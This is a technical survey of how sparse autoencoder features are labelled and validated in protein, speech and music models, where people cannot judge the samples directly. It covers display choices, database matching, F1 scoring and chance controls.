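# Validating a model's internal features when people cannot judge the samples

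## How features are normally read, and where human perception fails

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. Developers can therefore measure how well a network performs without knowing how it works. To learn more, many researchers split the network's internal state into parts and write a short description of each one. Validation means checking whether those descriptions are right. For networks that process text, people usually do this by reading the passages associated with a part and judging whether its description fits. This requires someone who can read the material, and such a person may not exist for networks that process protein sequences, heart traces, fractions of a second of sound or chess positions.

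### Activations, features and mixed neurons

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studies the small version of ESM-2, a language model for proteins. Each of the model's six layers produces 320 numbers for every amino acid in the protein.

Reading such a list one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron is often active on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

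The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if it gives each property a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. These directions are called features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five properties with two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so when one property is present, it also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This interference does little harm when properties are rare, because they seldom occur together.

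### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the right account, a researcher has to recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ ($n$ numbers) into feature activations $\mathbf{z}$ ($m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $n$):

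$$\mathbf{z} = f(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder then adds the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ back up, each in proportion to its activation $z_j$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to make this loss small:

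$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it penalises using many features at once. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations.

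A layer with three neurons and four features illustrates the arithmetic. The feature directions are (1, 1, 1) for citations, (1, −1, −1) for dialogue, (−1, 1, −1) for HTTP requests and (−1, −1, 1) for Korean text, and all offsets are zero. SAEs often scale directions to length one, but whole numbers are easier to follow. A citation of strength 2 produces the activations (2, 2, 2), and dialogue of strength 2 produces (2, −2, −2). The first neuron has an activation of 2 in both cases, so sorting inputs by that neuron mixes citations with dialogue.

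The encoder avoids the mixture by comparing the activations with each whole direction. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides by 3. For (2, 2, 2) the results are 2, −⅔, −⅔ and −⅔. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, which leaves $\mathbf{z}$ = (2, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 2, 2). Citations at strength 3 plus every other feature at strength 1 would also give exactly (2, 2, 2), but those feature activations sum to 6 instead of 2. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, so training favours the simpler answer. Interference appears when citations and dialogue occur together, both at strength 2. The activations are then (4, 0, 0), and this encoder gives each of the two features a strength of only 1.33.

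An SAE's loss does not measure meaning, and a low loss does not guarantee that the SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were frequent ones, so an SAE may miss a rare biological motif. It seems safest to treat the directions an SAE finds as candidates.

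### From activating samples to a label

The features in an SAE are identified only by number. To label one, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of inputs, records the feature's activation at every position, and looks for what the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values have in common. A description of what they share becomes the label. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this as the simplest method available and insist that the label is a hypothesis.

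Language models can examine the samples in place of people. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes how Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron, asked what they shared, and scored the answer by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on new text. On neurons of the older model GPT-2, the labels matched actual behaviour well for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). SAE features are easier to label. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language account of the work by Bricken and colleagues, a human evaluator who did not know which items were features and which were neurons rated the features far higher for interpretability. The basic approach has changed little since then. Meng, Guo and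 colleagues (2026) note in *SAEVerbalizer* that explaining SAE features still relies mainly on observing them from outside.

A feature for Arabic script is one of the best-documented successes. Arabic characters have their own ranges of character codes, so Bricken and colleagues could use a program to score text for Arabic script instead of relying on the top few samples. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text on which the feature was active. The share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. A label based only on the strongest samples may therefore fit the weaker ones poorly.

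Samples can mislead people even when they are readable text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined a neuron in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they reported historical events, often starting with a date, and sentences from novels suggested a third pattern. The researchers then asked two annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. A visible pattern is therefore weak evidence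 that a direction represents anything in the model.

### Where perception fails

In all these cases, a person could at least tell what each sample was. With other kinds of data, that ability fails in four ways that need different remedies.

Sometimes people cannot interpret the raw input by looking at it. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Simon and Zou found an ESM-2 feature that is active on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The relevant stretch of the protein is hundreds of amino acids long, so each activating sample is a long string of letters with two highlighted. An ordinary reader cannot tell from the letters that the protein is a recombinase, or why those two positions matter. Simon and Zou note that judging such features takes specialist knowledge, which makes evaluation harder than it is for language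 or images. This knowledge is available in databases and textbooks, but not in the sample.

People can hear the audio that a speech model processes, but at a coarser time scale than the model's features. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, which split a recording into 20-millisecond frames. A feature can be active on one frame and inactive on the next, and a frame played alone sounds like little more than a click. The researchers joined active frames into two-second clips and passed these to a program that writes captions for audio. One feature was active on the sound "ba", but its label was "a man is speaking", which may well be true of the clips but doesn't identify the sound that activates the feature. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the captioning program, which was trained mainly on music and general sounds.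 A human listener could easily make the same mistake, because people notice a voice more readily than a fraction of a syllable.

Specialists can also miss a property that is visible in an image at a scale people can easily see. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do by looking. Sex is a familiar concept and is listed in the patient's record, so researchers can confirm that the network has the information, but they don't know which visible cue reveals it.

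The hardest case is a concept that no person has, as with some chess plans that grandmasters do not understand. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but hesitated because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet recognises. A milder case is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Sharkey and colleagues recall that it used a Fourier transform, in effect treating numbers as waves, and that researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. This case is milder because the mathematics was already known and researchers only had to recognise it. A new concept has no name to use as a label and no existing record to consult. People will probably label it wrongly rather than leave it unlabelled, because they tend to project their own concepts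 onto whatever they are shown.

These failures can look the same to a reader, who sees a set of samples with no visible pattern. Fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found match known concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The rest could be known properties that the database does not record, properties new to biology, or accidents of SAE training, and further inspection of the samples will not distinguish between these possibilities.

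### Four claims in one label

Anyone who writes "this feature encodes zinc-binding sites" makes four claims: that the activating samples share something, that these words describe it, that the model uses it, and that it matches something in the world, here the places where proteins hold zinc. Treating these as one claim does little harm when the samples are English text, but with proteins some of the claims can be true while others are false. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) complain in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers routinely confuse whether a feature is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything.

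A judge can see that four samples belong together and a fifth does not, without being able to say why. But the random directions in BERT show how little such a judgment proves.

A feature's description should apply everywhere the feature is active and nowhere else. Jedryszek and Crook found a feature in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, that is active on the amino acid histidine. The label "histidine" would be accurate wherever the feature is active but too broad, because in proteins that contain the three-letter motif histidine–arginine–aspartate, the feature is active only on the histidine of that motif. "The histidine of this motif" is a much better label, although the feature was active on only nine of the 23 such motifs in the data.

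Activating samples cannot show whether the model uses a feature. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the data that the network does not use, as Bricken and colleagues point out. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that looking at a neuron's top inputs encourages people to assume the neuron is responsible for a specific part of the task. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, add that a feature can influence which other words a language model attends to without corresponding to any recognisable word itself. Its activating samples would give no sign of that role.

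A feature can match something real without the model using it. Jedryszek and Crook found four features that were 6 to 13 times more common at recorded zinc sites than elsewhere on the same kinds of amino acid, but they say this does not establish that Boltz-1 uses them. A match can also arise by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gives the example of an SAE with 32,000 features, hundreds of which may appear to track whether a text is positive or negative, most of them by accident.

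Tests of these claims often use probes, ablation and steering. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a known quantity, such as a patient's age, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Ablation and steering are interventions, in which researchers change a feature's activation and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes the feature by subtracting $z_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from $\mathbf{x}$ in the notation above, while steering strengthens or weakens it.

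A negative control is a case where a sound test should find nothing, such as a random direction or an untrained network. Many tests do badly on these controls. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their SAEs at or near random values, and these SAEs still scored 0.87 on a standard automated interpretability measure, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common measures do not always separate a trained network from one with random weights. Each test in the table below therefore needs its own negative control.

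| Claim in the label | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The samples share something | Intruder tests, in which a person or a language model must pick out the one sample that does not activate the feature |
| The words describe it | Predictions about samples the labeller has not seen; comparison with reference annotations, meaning facts recorded independently of the model; panels of specialists who judge altered examples; for a concept without a name, teaching it to people and testing whether they can apply it |
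| The model uses it | Interventions |
| It matches something in the world | Reference annotations; probes for known measurements; new data from the laboratory or the clinic |

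## Turning samples into something a person can inspect

To propose a label for testing, a researcher has to put the activating samples into a form that a person can inspect. For a 20-millisecond frame of sound, the researcher can play the seconds around it, draw them as a picture, look up which speech sound the speaker was making, or have a program describe the clip. These displays can lead to different labels for the same feature.

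Aparin and colleagues tried five displays on their SAEs for Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which was trained to fill in hidden stretches of English recordings. Each SAE covers one layer and has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active on an average frame.

### Clips, pictures and existing labels

The simplest display is the sound itself. Aparin and colleagues gathered 1,000 reference clips of speech and everyday sounds and inspected the ones that activated each feature most. A listener can recognise a laugh or a sneeze at once, but listening to many clips is slow. Singh, Cherep and Maes estimated how long this would take for MusicGen, a program that generates music, in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025). One of their SAEs has 65,536 features. If only 1% of them were worth labelling, playing ten 10-second clips for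 each would take about 18 hours, not counting time to think.

Listeners also need to know which moment in a clip activates the feature. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a November 2024 study of Whisper, Sadov marked the moments of strongest activation on a spectrogram, which shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and energy as brightness. Using this display, Sadov found a feature that is active at the boundaries between words, even where the speaker does not pause. Another feature, in the largest Whisper model, is active in the gaps where a writer would put a comma. Someone who only heard the clips would probably have listened to the words and missed both features.

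Aparin and colleagues took spectrograms of one second of sound centred on each frame where a feature was active, then averaged them point by point. This blurred the particular words and left only recurring patterns. If a feature marks the start of a word, its average should show energy to the right of centre, and if it marks the end, the energy should be to the left. Two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer fit these patterns, and their activations lined up with the beginning and end of speech in actual recordings.

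An average like this doesn't let us tell the start of speech from any other sudden rise in loudness, such as a drumbeat. The speech label is still plausible here because the researchers chose the features from among those most specific to speech rather than music or other sounds. It is less clear whether the features mark the edges of words or of whole stretches of speech. Averages can also mislead when a feature responds to two different things, since the average of a bleat and a laugh matches neither sound.

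Checking features against existing labels takes less work. The reference clips came with labels such as "laughter" or "whisper", so Aparin and colleagues could use a program to check whether any single feature separated the clips with a given label from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of selected clips that have the label with the share of labelled clips that the feature selects. If both shares are 60%, for example, F1 is 0.6. The best-documented feature for whispering, in HuBERT's fourth layer, scored 0.6, so it is useful but far from a reliable detector. They also found features for laughter, sighing and sneezing, but did not reliably find any for breathing or animal sounds.

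Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread such concepts over many features. Another possibility is that the models group sounds differently from the people who wrote the labels. Sadov describes one Whisper feature as "animal bleating, human laughter, bird calls" and another as covering sirens and the cries of animals and infants. The sounds in each group are somewhat alike, but neither feature would score well on the label "animal".

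A feature can also get a good score by luck. The search tried many activation thresholds for each of thousands of features and accepted any feature whose F1 passed 0.5 at one of them. Some labels also had few clips, which makes a lucky pass more likely. To check for this, researchers can keep the same feature and threshold and score them again on new clips.

### Captions written by a program

Captioning does not require existing labels. Aparin and colleagues counted a frame as active if the feature's activation exceeded 0.1, and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to merge the captions for the two-second pieces of audio into one label. This gave labels that were not in the clips' own annotations, including "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping" and "birds chirping", but it also labelled the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

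The language model could not have fixed that label, because it received only the captions and could not recover distinctions they left out. Suppose one feature is active on "ba" and another on "da". If the captioning program describes both sets of clips as a man speaking, the two features get the same label, however capable the language model is.

The way the clips were prepared added to the problem. A two-second clip holds 100 frames, which may come from many moments and speakers. For a feature that is active on the vowel "A", the clips contained many people making the same isolated sound, which the captioning program could wrongly describe as a conversation. The low threshold may also have biased the labels towards speech, because most of the test recordings were speech and frequent weak activations could outweigh a rarer sound that activated the feature strongly.

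Newer captioning systems describe speech in more detail, but mostly the same kind of detail. The benchmark in the *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) compares captions on 13 attributes, including accent, speed, emotion and a summary of what the speaker said. None concerns individual speech sounds. *SonicCaps* (2026), a large collection of machine-written captions, comes from a captioning model that was instructed not to transcribe speech. *SonicCaps* also reports that captions based on sound alone sometimes described things that were not there, especially when the sound was ambiguous. This error is a particular danger when labelling features, because many features produce ambiguous clips.

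The choice of clips matters as much as the captions. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, labelled features of Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They ranked clips by

$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation over the clip and $c$ is the fraction of the clip on which it is active. Take two clips of ten frames each. In one, the feature has strength 10 on a single frame, and in the other it has strength 2 on five frames. The mean is 1 in both, but the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second clip ranks higher. The researchers reasoned that a brief burst may not contain a complete sound that anyone could describe.

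The researchers then compared the resulting labels with the categories of a public sound collection. The labels reached an F1 of 0.60, versus 0.42 when the researchers ranked clips by mean activation alone and 0.15 when they picked clips at random. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 features rated the labels 4.29 out of 5 on average.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on an arbitrary feature. Faisal and colleagues labelled only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike according to CLAP, a model that measures how similar sounds and texts are in meaning. They also used CLAP to decide whether a label matched a category. If CLAP can't distinguish "ba" from "da", neither step would reveal that a label misses the difference. Random clips are also an easy control to beat, and clips chosen by random directions, as in the BERT study, would be a harder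 one.

### Phonemes, and what chance would give

For speech features, a phoneme transcript provides labels that captions lack. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the first sound in "bat" or "pat". Aparin and colleagues used a forced aligner, a program that takes a recording and its text and finds when each phoneme begins and ends. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the feature was active.

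They then scored the labels on 1,000 recordings of read speech. A frame counted as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Whisper's final layer scored 0.92 and HuBERT's scored 0.89.

The words "at least one" make these scores hard to interpret. A frame can have ten active features with ten different labels and still count as correct. If $k$ labelled features are active, and a fraction $p$ of all labels name the right phoneme, then labels handed out at random would produce a match with probability

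$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 40 equally common phonemes, $p$ is 0.025. Ten labelled features would then match by chance on 22% of frames, 25 on 47%, and 50 on 72%. For a common phoneme that accounts for 10% of the labels, ten features would match by chance on 65% of its frames. The chance score could therefore be low or quite high, depending on how many of the roughly 50 active features have a label and pass the activation threshold. Shuffling the labels among the features and rescoring would measure the chance score, but Aparin and colleagues report no such control.

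Both reported scores are above these estimates, so the labels very likely contain real information about phonemes. However, the scores do not show that any single label is good. If three labels are each right half the time and their errors are independent, at least one will match on 87.5% of frames, and with four labels this rises to about 94%. Judging one feature's label requires measuring how often the phoneme is present when that feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the phoneme is present.

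Alignment can also attach the wrong sound to a feature, because a single frame can carry information about neighbouring speech sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using arithmetic on model activations. In these models, subtracting the activations for "d" from those for "b" and adding those for "t" gives something close to "p". In the later layers of HuBERT and two similar models, the middle frame of one sound also supported this arithmetic for the sounds just before and after it, while ordinary spectral measurements did not. The models represented the three positions along directions at roughly right angles to one another.

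A feature could encode "the previous sound was a b". The aligner would match the frames where the feature is active to the sound after the b, usually a vowel, and the feature would get a vowel's label or none. Comparing each feature with the previous and next phonemes as well as the current one would catch this.

The right display also depends on the feature's layer. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports that pitch, stress and phoneme boundaries are readable in low layers, while phoneme identity is clearest in HuBERT's upper-middle layers. A phoneme transcript may therefore be a poor display for a low-layer feature, even one that responds only to speech.

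### One vowel, many features

A feature with a correct phoneme label may not be the model's only representation of that phoneme. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well each distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a simple classifier after each removal. The classifier could barely recognise "A" after 1,152 removals, about 19% of all features. It could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% were gone.

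When Aparin and colleagues started with no features and added them, one or two were enough to recognise a vowel. A listener who inspected those features would probably label them correctly but might wrongly conclude that they hold all the model's information about the vowel. The number of features that must be removed to lose the vowel also depends on the classifier. A standard classifier, which penalises large weights, could no longer recognise the vowel after only 160–400 removals. The researchers consider the larger number found without the penalty more realistic, because the penalty can hide information that remains. But the version without a penalty was unstable because they had fewer recordings than features.

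This may be typical of speech models. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio models in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* and found that the speech models spread the evidence for a category over broad sets of mixed features. CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match sounds with text, concentrated it in about eight features on average. Inspecting features one by one is therefore more likely to work for CLAP-HTSAT than for Whisper or HuBERT.

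### Comparing features with listeners' brains

Aparin and colleagues also compared features with brain activity, which requires no words at all. They used recordings of 19 people listening to 15 minutes of an audiobook. The recordings came from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the researchers used one electrode at the back of the head. For each feature they fitted the model

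$$r(t)=\sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)+\varepsilon(t)$$

Here $s$ is the feature's activation over time, $r$ is the EEG signal and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the signal that the feature does not explain. The weight $w(\tau)$ shows how strongly the signal follows the feature after a delay of $\tau$. The researchers used six minutes of data to choose the most promising delays and tested them on the other nine minutes.

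Of the 1,000 features tested from each model, about 1% of Whisper's (roughly 10) and 1.5% of HuBERT's (roughly 15) correlated significantly with the signal after a correction for the number of tests. The correction makes it unlikely that these correlations are due to chance, and many of the features are active mainly on particular vowels.

A correlation shows that the feature and the brain signal both follow something in the recording, but that something could be very simple. Vowels are loud, and brains respond to changes in loudness, so a vowel feature could correlate with EEG even if the brain signal contained no information about which vowel was spoken. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, found that simple properties of the sound could account for the apparent benefit of using phonemes to predict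 brain activity in 24 people who listened to an hour-long story.

The same problem affects comparisons with whole models. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2025) reports that simple, known features of speech account for most of the match between brain recordings and three speech models, including Whisper and HuBERT, although some information about meaning remained. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that several studies predicted brain activity better than chance even from untrained language models, whose weights are random.

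These comparisons seem more useful for studying the brain than for labelling features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used SAE features to describe what small regions of the brain respond to, and the features predicted those responses as accurately as the models' full activations did. Such descriptions depend on already knowing what the features encode. To support a label with EEG, a researcher would at least have to add loudness and similar measurements to the equation above and show that the feature still improves the prediction.

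### Music features without an established name

Music theory has a rich vocabulary, so features that fall outside it are especially interesting. Singh and colleagues looked for such features in MusicGen. They averaged each feature's activation over whole clips of about ten seconds and discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of clips. This left 4,697 features across all their SAEs, and they labelled each one from the ten clips that activated it most strongly. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos.

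Other features sounded coherent but had no established term. Singh and colleagues describe one as "electronic beeps and boops" and another as bell-like sounds that waver. A third was active when any single instrument held a single note. A fourth responded to sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing of computer-generated performance. Listeners can hear all of these and describe them in ordinary words, but music theory lacks terms for them. The researchers wrote these labels by hand for selected examples, and they treat such features as hypotheses for music theorists to refine or reject.

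Automatic labelling has trouble with these cases. Singh and colleagues compared Gemini, a general model that can write any label, with classifiers that choose from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. Eighty people listened to clips and picked the best of several proposed labels. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the fixed lists and 3.19 for Gemini. Fixed lists seem more dependable for familiar music, but they cannot name anything that is not on them. Confidence is also weaker evidence than accuracy, since people can feel sure of a pattern that the clips share only by accident.

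People can also inspect a music feature by altering the sound and seeing what changes. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, shifted recordings up by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, and trained linked SAEs on the original and shifted versions. They could then go from a feature for the C major chord to the one for C sharp major, and so on. In several cases the path returned to its start after 12 steps, so one label could name all 12 features.

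One unexpected ring in the model MuQ had features that were active on chords built on the fourth note of the scale, such as E flat in a piece in B flat major. Because the label depends on the key as well as the chord, it would be difficult to work out from a few clips. Lin and Xia checked the ring by using it to identify the keys of other recordings, and it did slightly better than a classifier trained with labels. A second model, MusicFM, had rings for major and minor chords but not this one. Lin and Xia's method encourages features to line up across pitch shifts, so a ring alone is weak evidence, but this ring's absence from MusicFM suggests that the method does not produce it in every model.

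Some properties are easier to measure than to describe. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) related features to measured pitch, loudness and brightness of tone because they judged that audio models could not yet describe features reliably. A simple predictor using the features identified the right pitch among 66 options 75–87% of the time, but the right brightness among 20 options only 17–46% of the time. Measurements like these suit features whose activation varies smoothly, but they cover only the properties that someone thought to measure.

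### Choosing a display

A good first step is to check how long a feature stays active. If it stays active for seconds, listening to whole clips or captioning them is reasonable. If it is active for only a few frames at a time, averaging over a clip will favour clips where something else lasts longer, so a spectrogram with the active moments marked is a better choice. The clips should include moderate and weak activations as well as the strongest.

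The display also needs to show the difference that matters, which a researcher can check before labelling anything. For a suspected "ba" feature, the researcher can give the captioning program recordings of the same speaker saying "ba", "da" and "pa". If the captions are the same, the program cannot label the feature, and a phoneme transcript is the obvious alternative. The transcript should include the neighbouring sounds, because the feature might respond to the "b", the vowel or the change from one to the other.

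If a feature has no candidate label yet, a display with a fixed vocabulary is risky because it will return the nearest available term, even if none fits. It is safer to start with marked clips and spectrograms, then make controlled changes to the sound, such as its pitch, speaker or loudness. If the feature still looks mixed, the right unit to interpret may be a group of features.

Researchers should check a label with a different display from the one that produced it, using recordings that played no part in choosing the label. If the label "a man is speaking" came from a captioning program, more captions from that program would probably repeat it, whereas a phoneme transcript could show that the feature is inactive during most of the man's speech.

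## Labelling features from curated databases

A phoneme transcript lets a researcher label a speech feature without listening to the samples. Protein researchers have much richer records, because biologists have spent decades documenting what individual stretches of proteins do. A program can compare those records with a feature's activations, one amino acid at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, which describes similar work on models of cells, argues that biology therefore offers a ground truth that language lacks. That is mostly fair, but the records have gaps, and the rules for comparing them with features affect which labels the features receive.

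### What ESM-2 learns and what Swiss-Prot records

A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acid, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. ESM-2 learned from the order alone. Meta trained it on more than 250 million sequences, according to *GAC-BiT-CNN*, a study that uses the model to identify a class of enzymes. Training hides some amino acids in each sequence, and the model has to predict them from the rest. The loss is

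$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i\in M}\log P(a_i \mid S_{\text{masked}})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $a_i$ is the amino acid that belongs at position $i$, and $S_{\text{masked}}$ is the sequence with the hidden positions blank. Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids costs 3.0 per position. Giving the right one a probability of one half costs 0.69.

A model can lower this loss by learning patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. Some positions hardly ever change, because a change there would break the protein, and some pairs of positions tend to change together. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that such models store common motifs and contacts between amino acids rather than the physics of folding. The training data doesn't label any motif as a zinc-binding site, so if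 a feature lines up with those sites, the model learned the pattern from unlabelled sequences.

The labels come from Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that curators review by hand. It gives each protein's name and function. For many proteins, it also records where the protein binds a metal, which amino acids carry out its chemical reaction, and where each domain begins and ends. A domain is a section of the protein chain that folds as a unit and can be hundreds of amino acids long.

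### Matching features to annotations

Simon and Zou ran five million sequences through the smallest ESM-2 and trained SAEs on the activations from each layer. Each SAE had 10,240 features, or 32 for every neuron. They trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on a small part of the data. Because they selected the SAEs for agreement with the database, SAEs chosen another way would probably agree with it less.

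They then scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 by dividing its activations by the highest value it reached on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. An annotation is either present or absent, so they also needed a threshold above which a feature counts as active. They tried five (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the one that scored best for each pairing of a feature with an annotation. With 433 kinds of annotation, which they call concepts, this comes to about 22 million comparisons per layer.

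Some of those comparisons would succeed by chance. To guard against this, Simon and Zou split the proteins in half and counted a match only if it passed in both halves. However, the split was random and Swiss-Prot contains many closely related proteins, so if a feature recognises one family in the first half, the second half will contain near-copies of the same proteins. A stricter split would keep similar sequences on the same side, as Adams and colleagues did when they trained probes.

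A label can also fail on new data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on new genomes. In some, it was active almost only in the prophage regions, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. As a prophage detector, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. The label is useful, but anyone relying on it for a particular genome could be badly misled.

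### Precision, recall and F1

Simon and Zou scored each match by F1, as Aparin and colleagues did for sounds. F1 combines two shares, precision and recall. Recall is normally the share of annotated amino acids on which the feature is active, but this penalises features that are more specific than the database, such as the one that marks just two positions in tyrosine recombinases. On the 45 recombinases in the test set, that feature had a precision of 1 and an ordinary recall of 0.011, so its F1 was about 0.02.

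The researchers therefore counted recall by domain. A domain counts as found if the feature is active on at least one of its amino acids:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{active amino acids with the annotation}}{\text{all active amino acids}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{domains found}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

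Under this rule the recombinase feature has a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 1.0.

Suppose another feature is active on 50 amino acids, and 40 of them lie inside annotated domains of one kind. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8. The database lists 20 such domains, each 100 amino acids long, and the feature is active somewhere in 15 of them, so its recall by domain is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 / 1.55, or 0.77. Ordinary recall, which counts amino acids, would be only 40/2,000, or 0.02, and F1 would be 0.04.

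The domain rule is reasonable, but it makes high recall easy to achieve. A feature active on a random 1% of amino acids would touch about 87% of domains that are 200 amino acids long, because 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is 0.87. For long domains, precision is therefore nearly the only check on a feature, and the passing mark of 0.5 does not require much precision. A feature that touches every domain passes with a precision just above one third, so nearly two thirds of its active amino acids can lie outside the annotation.

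Simon and Zou matched three features to the same annotation, which marks the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a group of proteins in the outer membranes of bacteria. One feature had an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, are active on barrel-shaped proteins more broadly. If they were active on every annotated barrel, their precision would be only about 66% and 44%. An automatic match would give all three features the same label, which would be too narrow for these two. Anyone using such a label should check precision and recall separately, and look at what else activates the feature.

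### Raw neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou applied the same matching to ESM-2's own neurons. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched an annotation, compared with up to 2,548 SAE features. But a layer has 320 neurons and its SAE has 10,240 features, so the difference in shares is smaller, about 14% against 25%. The neurons covered 15 different concepts and the SAE features covered 143. This is a more informative comparison, though the SAE still had far more candidates to match to each concept.

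A large number of features is not enough to produce the matches with biological concepts. As a control, the researchers shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's sets of weights, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model, and repeated the matching. These SAEs also had thousands of features, but none matched a concept.

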